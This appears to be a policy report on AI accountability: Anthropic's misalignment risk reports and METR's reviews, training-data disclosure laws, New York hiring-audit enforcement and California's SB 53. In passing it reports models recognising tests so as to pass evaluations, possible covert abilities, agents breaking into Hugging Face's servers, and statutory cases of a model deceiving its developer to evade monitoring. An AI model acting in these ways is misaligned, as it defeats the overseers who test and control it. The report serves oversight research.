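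The formula for silence from the start of this report shows how much the evidence from a pass depends on the share of misaligned models the assessment would catch. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of hidden misalignment is 10% before the assessment and that a sound model always passes. If the assessment would catch 80% of misaligned models, a pass lowers the chance to 2.2%. If it would catch only 20%, because the others recognise the test, a pass lowers the chance only to 8.2%. The International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic lists the same problem among the limitations of its assessment.

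The evidence has other weak points. The August report covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, which had not gone through all the tests that precede a release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic also had an instance of Mythos 5 compare a draft section with internal messages, documents and code. Its review, produced in 24 minutes, called the section largely faithful but pointed out that a mechanism for excluding data from training had failed repeatedly and that some tests had leaked into the training data. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. They are useful because the company can check them against its records. The model's general approval is worth much less because the model's trustworthiness is itself in question.

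### A safeguard that was switched off

The closest parallel to the Nimrod's missing fire suppression is in the report's section on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and also the logging that should have revealed the problem.

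Anthropic published its February report during this period. It has since acknowledged that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it now rates the risk at that time as low instead of very low. As with the refuelling valve, the report left out a route by which harm could occur. Someone outside the team could have found the gap by sending a harmless request, designed to trigger the classifiers, through every platform that reached the models.

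Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 screen everything the contractors had written, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, provided the screening missed little. Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind were more likely than it had thought.

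### Confirmation bias and how to counter it

The people who prepared the Nimrod safety case looked for support for a conclusion they already held, and the structure of a safety case doesn't prevent this. GSN may even encourage it, because the diagram starts from the conclusion. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, warned of "false comfort in complexity" and recalled GSN diagrams that were yards long. Sujan (2016) cites studies suggesting a lack of evidence that safety cases are effective as a tool for regulators. Haddon-Cave still calls them invaluable when used properly, and defenders of the method have proposed several ways to make proper use more likely.

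The most direct way to check a safety case is to have someone independent challenge its argument. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has done this for Anthropic since the 2025 pilot. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, found the evidence generally clear but asked for more analysis in places.

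METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) was more critical. METR judged that the February report's argument about AI that automates AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, although METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The argument also overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR maintained these objections even after accounting for the revisions it expected Anthropic to make.

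How much a reviewer can find depends on access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. A review of this kind can find bad reasoning, but it would probably have missed the false statement about the Nimrod's fire suppression, which was consistent with the rest of the aircraft's safety case.

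METR had far more access for its work on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public can do little to check this judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, but Anthropic kept custody of the evidence, so readers have to trust METR's verification. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

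An independent body can also write the assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot that assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Independent authorship removes the developer's influence over the conclusion, although METR still depended on the companies to take part.

Authors can also attach defeaters to the claims in a safety case. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it, and the author must either answer it or leave it visibly open. For H73, "the duct may also be hot in flight" would have been a defeater, and answering it would have meant asking a crew. Anthropic's August report has a similar section listing four limitations, including the possibility that its models have stronger covert abilities than the company believes. A separate list is less demanding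 for authors than attaching objections to individual claims, because it leaves readers to work out which parts of the argument each limitation weakens.

Stating the author's confidence in each claim also helps, because a critic can go straight to the weakest. Anthropic does this with phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", but readers cannot tell exactly how these combine, and the overall rating may not follow from them. In August Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from very low to low because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. It added that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating, and The Next Web reports that the decision was contested inside the company. The change was prudent, but the published argument does not lead to the new rating.

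Finally, the people responsible can revise a safety case as operating data come in. If the Nimrod's project team had been required to reopen any hazard whose actual frequency exceeded the estimate, it would have had to reconsider the fire risk in light of the leak records. Anthropic made such an update when it corrected its February rating, though by then the contractor platforms had been unprotected for eleven months.

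Updates and reviews also have to arrive in time. The August report came out on 14 August and assessed models as they stood on 15 July. METR's conclusion that those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold did not appear until 5 November, 16 weeks after the July cutoff. The Nimrod had been in service for more than 30 years when BAE Systems began the aircraft's safety case. An AI company can replace a model within months, so the public may not see an outside review until after the company has done so.

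## Training-data summaries under Californian and EU law

Companies choose most of what goes into a system card or a safety case, and training data is among the subjects they disclose least. California and the European Union now require developers to publish a summary of their training data. The EU wants these summaries to help people enforce their rights, including copyright, while California's legislators wanted them to help consumers compare products.

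### What the two laws require

| | California: Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) | EU: Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covers | Generative AI released since 2022 and open to Californians, including free products | General-purpose AI models on the EU market |
| Form | A "high-level summary" on 12 topics, in any format | The Commission's template |
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
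| Enforced by | No named agency; probably the state's Attorney General | The AI Office, since 2 August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $2,500 per violation, under a general law on unfair competition | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

In California, developers must disclose, for example, the sources or owners of their datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the data include personal information or copyrighted material (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill became vaguer as it went through the legislature. It first asked for "a description" of the data. After opponents raised concerns about trade secrets and technical feasibility, legislators settled for a high-level summary, and they later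 allowed developers to give dataset sizes as ranges.

The EU's template is more specific. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes it as a six-page form in three parts. The first part identifies the provider and the model and lists the types of data, such as text or images, with a size range for each. The second lists the data sources: public datasets, private datasets, web pages collected by the provider's software, data from users, synthetic data (generated by other AI models) and anything else. In the third, the provider explains how it dealt with legal limits on data mining and removed illegal content.

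### A detailed summary and a thin one

Blankvoort and colleagues scored five documents against up to 242 criteria. The best came from the Swiss AI Initiative, for its Apertus models, and the worst from Microsoft, for Phi-4. These are their scores for transparency, meaning how clear, complete, consistent and correct each part was:

| Part of the template | Apertus | Phi-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider, model and types of data | 75% | 71% |
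| Public datasets | 100% | 4% |
| Private datasets | 100% | 54% |
| Pages collected from the web | 100% | 0% |
| Data from users | 100% | 0% |
| Synthetic and other data | 100% | 9% |
| Legal limits and illegal content | 100% | 52% |

The Swiss team filled in every field and wrote "not applicable" where a question did not apply. Microsoft left out the details about user data. When asked whether it had trained the model on public data, it wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

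The comparison is somewhat unfair to Microsoft. It had not labelled the file as an Article 53 summary, and it released Phi-4 in December 2024, so it has until August 2027 to publish one. Apertus's developers also had less to explain, because a provider that did not use some type of data can skip the follow-up questions without losing marks. The scores mostly measure how well a provider filled in the form, so a clear and complete but false answer could still score well.

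Large developers have since published summaries, but not very good ones. The AI Accountability Lab, which developed the scoring method, had graded 64 summaries on its website *GPAI Training Transparency* by early December 2026. None from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta scored above C+. The summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The lab treats optional fields as mandatory, so a low grade does not prove a breach of the law.

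Even so, some of the omissions are serious. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without stating which version they used. No provider listed the websites it collected from, although the template asks for them. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly taking its users' comments to train Claude, and the lab found no information on such sources in Anthropic's summary.

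### Looking for one book

Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a company trained its model on her book. Shen and colleagues divide disclosures about data into levels, and only some of these could give her an answer:

| Level | What an outsider gets | What the novelist learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1a. Dataset information | A description of the data's sources, size and processing | Perhaps that the data include books |
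| 1b. Supply chain information | A description of how the company obtained the data, and from whom | Perhaps that it licensed books from her publisher |
| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no to the question of whether a given document is in the data | Whether her book is there |
| 2b. Subset access | Part of the data | Very little, unless the part contains her book |
| 2c. Full access | All the data | Whether her book is there, along with everyone else's work |

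Both laws stop at level 1, as do the datasheets for datasets discussed earlier. That is not enough for her. Google writes in its Californian statement that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". This is probably true, but the statement would read the same whether or not her book was in the data.

She could ask the model to recite the book. If it fails, she learns little, because a model can be trained on a text without being able to reproduce it. Success isn't conclusive either, since researchers have found that models can complete some passages word for word without having trained on them. A sample of the data would hardly help. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the data includes her book, not finding it in a random 1% of the documents lowers that chance only to 49.7%.

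A membership query is the least revealing disclosure that answers her question. She submits the text and gets a yes or a no, without seeing anyone else's work. The query still needs a definition of a match, because a search for identical wording could miss a translation or a copy full of scanning errors, while a short quotation might match a review of the book instead of the book itself. The company would also hold the data, so she would have to trust a "no" unless an independent party could inspect the dataset or the company could prove its answer cryptographically.

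Shen and colleagues found no policy that requires membership access. They use the term "specification gap" for this kind of mismatch between a law's goal and the disclosures it requires. The gap affects other goals too. To check whether the data represent a population fairly, an auditor needs a large random sample or the full dataset, not just a description. Learning that her book was in the training data would not settle the novelist's legal position either, because she would have no claim if the courts decided that training on copyrighted books is fair use.

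### The history of nutrition labels

Advocates of data transparency often compare these summaries to the nutrition labels on food. Shen and colleagues think the comparison is apt but discouraging. American labels became widespread after 1973, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a standard format. Citing the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling, they report that the FDA tested random samples in 1994 and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture nevertheless stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels.

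Private lawsuits did not fill the gap. Federal law lets competitors sue over labels, but not consumers. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over a drink marketed as pomegranate juice while regulators were looking into POM's own health claims.

The 48% figure is old and concerns two vitamins, so it can't be used to estimate how many AI summaries are wrong. But the vitamin labels were easier to check than training-data summaries, because anyone could buy the product and send it to a laboratory. Nobody can work out from a finished model how many documents went into it, or whether the people who labelled them were paid what the company reports. A regulator has to see the data or wait for an insider to complain.

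The second gap, between what the law requires companies to disclose and what anyone can enforce, is wider in California than in the EU. AB 2013 does not provide for audits. A private plaintiff would have to show that she lost money because the company failed to disclose something, which is much harder than showing that it used her work, and she could not collect the civil penalties even if she won. The state's Justice Department has, however, requested funds to monitor and enforce the law.

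Shen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all posted disclosures by the time AB 2013 took effect, but judged that none was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI, from advertising tools to YouTube. OpenAI described its sources as public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every topic.

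### Why candour can be expensive

A truthful summary can become evidence against the company that wrote it. If a developer discloses that it trained on a collection of pirated books, the copyright holders learn whom they can sue. US copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes, so a list of 1,000 registered books could expose the developer to claims of $150 million. A developer that publishes a vague summary in California risks a penalty of $2,500 per violation, and a court would have to decide how many violations the summary amounts to. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may rationally prefer to break the disclosure law. The EU's fines are large enough to change this calculation, but only if the AI Office treats vagueness as a breach.

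Authors can sometimes get better information by suing. In a case against OpenAI, a US court allowed the plaintiffs to inspect training data. But a developer's own list may be doubtful even in court. According to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training data. The judge found it "rather fanciful" that there were no others.

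The third gap, the impact gap, is that even an honest and specific summary might change nothing. Readers have to understand the summary and have an alternative. If every capable model has trained on most of the public web, someone who objects has no other product to choose. Companies may also respond by changing the wording instead of the data. After the US made sesame a mandatory allergen on food labels, more products listed it, since a manufacturer runs little risk by declaring too much. Google's phrase "may include" gives it similar protection.

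Shen and colleagues therefore recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can interpret them for the public. The AI Accountability Lab's grades are an example of such interpretation, although the group had to spend much of its effort finding the documents.

### Trade secrets and the value of coarse summaries

Developers mainly object that a summary useful to the public would be more useful to their rivals. Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) sued California in December 2025 to stop AB 2013. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports xAI's argument that developers spend significant time and money finding good data and that the law would make them share the results without compensation. xAI also argues that even a partial list of sources could tell competitors what to collect.

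This is plausible for an unusual source or an exclusive licence, which would be more useful to a competitor than to most consumers, but much less plausible for the broad categories that companies have published. California's lawyers reply that xAI has not identified a specific secret that the law would force it to reveal. Membership queries could also expose secrets. One query reveals little, but a rival could send millions and map the dataset, so a company might have to restrict the service to people who can show that they own the work.

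Cost is a weaker objection to the summaries themselves. Shen and colleagues warn against rules that burden small companies without changing large ones. But several of the best EU summaries come from small, open projects such as Pleias and Apertus, so small developers can evidently manage the paperwork. These projects may find it easier to be open, though, because they have fewer secrets to protect.

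Even a coarse summary can give people information they can act on. Popular AI notes that an illustrator who learns a dataset's name and collection period can check whether her work was online at the time. If a provider names the version of Common Crawl it used, a website's owner can search that archive. If it names its web crawlers, the programs that collect pages, the owner can block them. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a Tech Policy Press article by the researchers who assigned the grades, acknowledges that the EU template has significant shortcomings but calls it "our best chance" of a glimpse into the leading models.

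Regulators have more to gain, because a published summary commits the company to a statement they can check against its internal records. AI researchers supporting California in court also argue that leaving training data undisclosed can hide personal information, illegal material and overlap with the tests used to evaluate a model, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). For creators, however, most of the benefit depends on details such as dataset versions and crawler names, which large developers have often left out.

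### Enforcement and the xAI case up to December 2026

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's case continues, but he did not decide whether the law is constitutional. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which the US Constitution protects less strongly than other speech. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals".

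The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case on 18 November. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a ruling against California could also threaten other AI disclosure laws. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the same court temporarily blocked California's disclosure rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk that month, but let the state require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy.

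In the EU, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, adds that the Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These channels matter because an employee may know of omissions from a summary that no outsider could discover. The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that the Office is investigating whether providers have complied with the summary rule.

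By early December, the Lab had found 80 summaries and believed that another 46 models lacked a required one. Some of those omissions may be lawful. For example, the Lab found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and one document might cover both if Sol is a modified version of Luna. Maynard's *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency* points out that the EU has no central register of summaries. An outsider who cannot find a summary therefore can't tell whether the provider failed to write one or put it on an obscure page.

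## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

Anyone looking for an audit of hiring software in New York City faces a similar difficulty, because failing to find one doesn't show that an employer broke the law. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring tools to have an independent auditor test those tools for racial and gender bias, and to publish the results. It was the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial software. The auditor calculates the figures, whereas companies write their own training-data summaries.

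### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, rank or classify candidates for a job or promotion. It applies only when the software substantially assists or replaces human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, takes this to mean that the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. The law therefore covers an employer that interviews only the 20 highest-scoring applicants, but not one that gives the score no more weight than a recruiter's rating.

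Under New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may use a covered tool only if an auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the latest results. At least ten business days beforehand, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request an alternative, but the employer need not offer one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it.

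Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a field study of the law, notes that the text does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant. A single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500.

### How an auditor computes an impact ratio

For each group, the auditor divides the number of candidates the tool selected by the number it assessed. The result is the group's selection rate. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) then has the auditor compare each rate with that of the most selected group:

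impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

Like the model card template, the rules also call for results by combination of groups, here sex with race or ethnicity. In this invented example, each group has 100 candidates:

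| Group | Selected | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 40 | 1.00 |
| White women | 38 | 0.95 |
| Black men | 38 | 0.95 |
| Black women | 28 | 0.70 |

The ratio is 0.85 both for all women compared with all men and for all Black candidates compared with all white candidates. Only the figures that combine sex and race show how badly Black women fare.

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it. This "four-fifths rule" is a convention, and Local Law 144 does not adopt it or set any other minimum. The law allows an employer to keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.70, or even 0.30, if it publishes the figure, though other discrimination laws still apply.

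A low ratio doesn't prove bias either. With 100 men and 100 women, a gap as large as 40 versus 28 would appear by chance about one time in twelve. Because ratios for small groups are unreliable, the rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups.

According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules leave open how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. Most employers rent their tools from vendors, and usually neither the employer nor its auditor can examine the vendor's model or training data. An audit can therefore show that a tool selects fewer women without showing why.

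### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices as a job seeker would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. Across 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample leaned towards firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about jobs such as warehouse work.

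It would be easy to conclude that 95% of employers were breaking the law. But employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and no outsider can see how much weight a company gives to a score. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing, and these have very different legal consequences:

| Possible reason | Would this be a breach? |
| --- | --- |
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
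| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it has judged wrongly |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to reduce legal risk | Yes |
| It posted the documents where the students did not find them | Perhaps, since the summary must be conspicuous |
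| It sends its notices by email or post | No, though this explains only a missing notice |

The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. If 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, 18 audits would mean that 90% had complied, but if 200 did, only 9% had. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

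### Why the published ratios look so good

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits were below 0.8. This may be because hiring tools treat demographic groups similarly, or because employers withhold unfavorable audits. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Some also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in New York had taken its audit down before the students began searching, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories.

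As with training-data summaries, disclosure can cost more than the fine, because a posted audit can be used as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. A more benign explanation is that an employer that gets a poor result may stop using the tool, as the law's supporters hoped, and its audit would then disappear too. One company told the researchers that it uses such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. The published ratios can't show which explanation matters more.

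The legal risk has changed since 2024, when a low ratio could attract the attention of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the commission, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking a foundational civil rights protection. Hendrix (2026), in *Newsletter September 6 2026*, identifies that protection as disparate-impact law. But JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes New York amendments that can make employers liable for an AI system's discriminatory impact unless they show, among other things, that the tool is job-related and necessary. Employers with poor audit results therefore still have a reason to keep them private.

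### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DCWP had examined 32 companies and found one problem. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies' audits and found at least 17 possible breaches. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. DCWP did not use its own workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, although it could have done both.

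The choice of companies was also a weakness. DCWP took the 32 names from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had identified employers with published audits. Its review therefore left out employers that had posted no audit, and these ran little risk of attracting attention.

DCWP otherwise waited for complaints, and it received two in two years, according to a software vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The same post reports that the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but a lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most test calls never reached the agency. Applicants who never received a notice also have no reason to suspect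 that software was involved.

DCWP had not asked to enforce the law. Its then commissioner told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the work (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described its approach as "education-first". The law therefore had the same enforcement gap that weakens training-data laws, even though the audits were public.

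### What the city has done since

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for filing complaints, better reviews of audits, checks that employers renew their audits each year, and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints are so rare, to set up a process for finding breaches without complaints, or to investigate fully the possible breaches that the Comptroller had found. These refusals matter more than the promises, because better handling of complaints won't uncover breaches by employers nobody complains about.

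WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since expanded the agency's budget and staff, and that the new commissioner, Sam Levine, is taking a more aggressive approach, with algorithmic decision-making as one focus. The agency also has a new research and analytics division. In the autumn Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). More staff would weaken DCWP's main excuse for relying on complaints, a lack of resources. It is less clear how much of the new effort will go to hiring audits, since pricing and subscriptions are also priorities.

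In November 2025 the City Council passed bills that create an office to audit city agencies' own AI tools and require it to publish a list of the systems it has assessed before deployment (New York City Council, *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office Other AI Initiatives*, 2025). Agencies have until now reported their own tools, and the State Comptroller criticised this practice in a later report, according to City & State (2026).

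### What a central register would add

New York City has no central collection of employers' audits. Each employer posts its own and can later take it down. In November 2025, Canada's federal government released a central register, though only of its own AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed this register, which lists 409 systems from 42 public bodies.

Each entry has fields such as the system's purpose, users, status, developer, data sources and intended results. Readers can find in one place what would otherwise take dozens of enquiries. Microsoft, for example, is the vendor named most often, with 46 systems. About 86% of the systems are for government employees. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool, which flags high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system on the list.

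But the entry barely explains what border officers do with a flag, so a traveller cannot learn whether an officer must act on it or can treat it as a hint. Across the register, entries rarely describe how departments train staff to use a system, and many omit its errors and limits. About a quarter do not specify their data. Das and colleagues studied only the register, so they can't say whether the training is poor or just undescribed. They argue that such omissions make AI look like a reliable tool instead of a set of decisions that people might contest.

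A central list also does not settle which systems belong on it. Chinook, a system that Canada's immigration department has used in processing visa and permit applications, does not appear under that name. Readers can't tell whether officials excluded it or listed it under another name.

A register of hiring software could reduce New York's uncertainty if every employer above a certain size had to file an entry, and those that consider their tools exempt had to give their reasons. A missing entry would then be a breach, and DCWP could check the reasons by asking how recruiters use the scores. Employers could still describe their practices misleadingly, but they could no longer withdraw an unfavourable audit without leaving a record.

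### Telling regulators and telling applicants

More detailed public entries would help people challenge decisions, but might also help them manipulate the systems. Eli Talbert, a data scientist, makes this argument in The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires*. Once people understood credit scoring, for instance, an industry grew up to raise their scores without making them more creditworthy. Talbert distinguishes "audit transparency", which gives regulators access to a system's design, training data and outcomes, from "operational transparency", which shows the people being evaluated how the system decides.

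Talbert would withhold the decision criteria from the people being evaluated when they have a strong incentive to game the system, they can work out how their inputs affect it, and the system measures a proxy for the outcome. Hiring software can easily meet these conditions. If applicants learn that a tool counts certain words in a CV, they can add the words without acquiring the skills.

Local Law 144 requires little disclosure that would help candidates game a hiring tool, however. A woman who reads that a tool has an impact ratio of 0.70 for women learns nothing about how to raise her own score. The candidate notice reveals more, but job advertisements usually list the desired qualifications anyway. Employers can game the audit more easily, because they know about the 0.8 convention and have some say over the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that an audit may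 exclude certain time periods, for example, as long as the summary discloses this.

Talbert acknowledges that secrecy also has drawbacks. People should at least know that an algorithm was involved and what general kinds of information it used, and they need a way to challenge the result. Regulators may also fail to act on information that only they can see, so Talbert proposes strengthening them. Independent auditors would have authority to inspect proprietary models, and companies would have to report significant disparities between groups to the regulator before complaints arise. Qualified researchers could study the details in secure facilities, as they already do with confidential US census data.

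New York's experience partly supports the objection. DCWP had a list of companies to review only because Cornell and the ACLU had found audits online. Confidential filing would have prevented this, but it might have given DCWP some of the unfavourable audits that employers withheld for fear of lawsuits. DCWP would still have needed people able to assess them. The Comptroller's staff found most of the possible breaches in material that DCWP had already reviewed, so more information alone would not have solved the problem.

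## California's frontier AI law and the reporting of safety incidents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires developers of frontier AI to report their own serious safety incidents to the state. New York City, by contrast, waited for complaints about hiring software and received two in two years. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and its first big test came that July. OpenAI was evaluating AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, when the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI announced the break-in itself. The state said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

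### What developers must publish and report

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York and Illinois use the same threshold, which is ten times the EU's, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which KPMG (2026) describes as those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. Summaries by the National Law Review and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee list these main duties:

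| Duty | Who must comply | Who gets the information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year | Large frontier developers | The public |
| Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model | All frontier developers, though large ones must include more | The public |
| Summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company | Large frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), in confidence |
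| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | All frontier developers | Cal OES, or another suitable authority in urgent cases |
| Run an anonymous channel for employees' safety concerns | Large frontier developers | The company |

A system card can serve as the report required at release. The law also forbids retaliation against employees who report safety risks, and those who win a retaliation case can recover their lawyers' fees.

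According to the committee's analysis, the law sets no particular standard for the framework. A developer must explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, but the explanation can be brief. Once the framework is published, however, the developer must follow it. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

This arrangement gives companies a reason to promise little. An investigator can check whether a developer kept a promise to test every model's hacking ability before its staff may use it, but a promise of "appropriate testing" is almost impossible to break. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

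### What counts as a critical safety incident

Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) and another summary in the National Law Review describe four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
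- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The statute counts this only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Possible causes include a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

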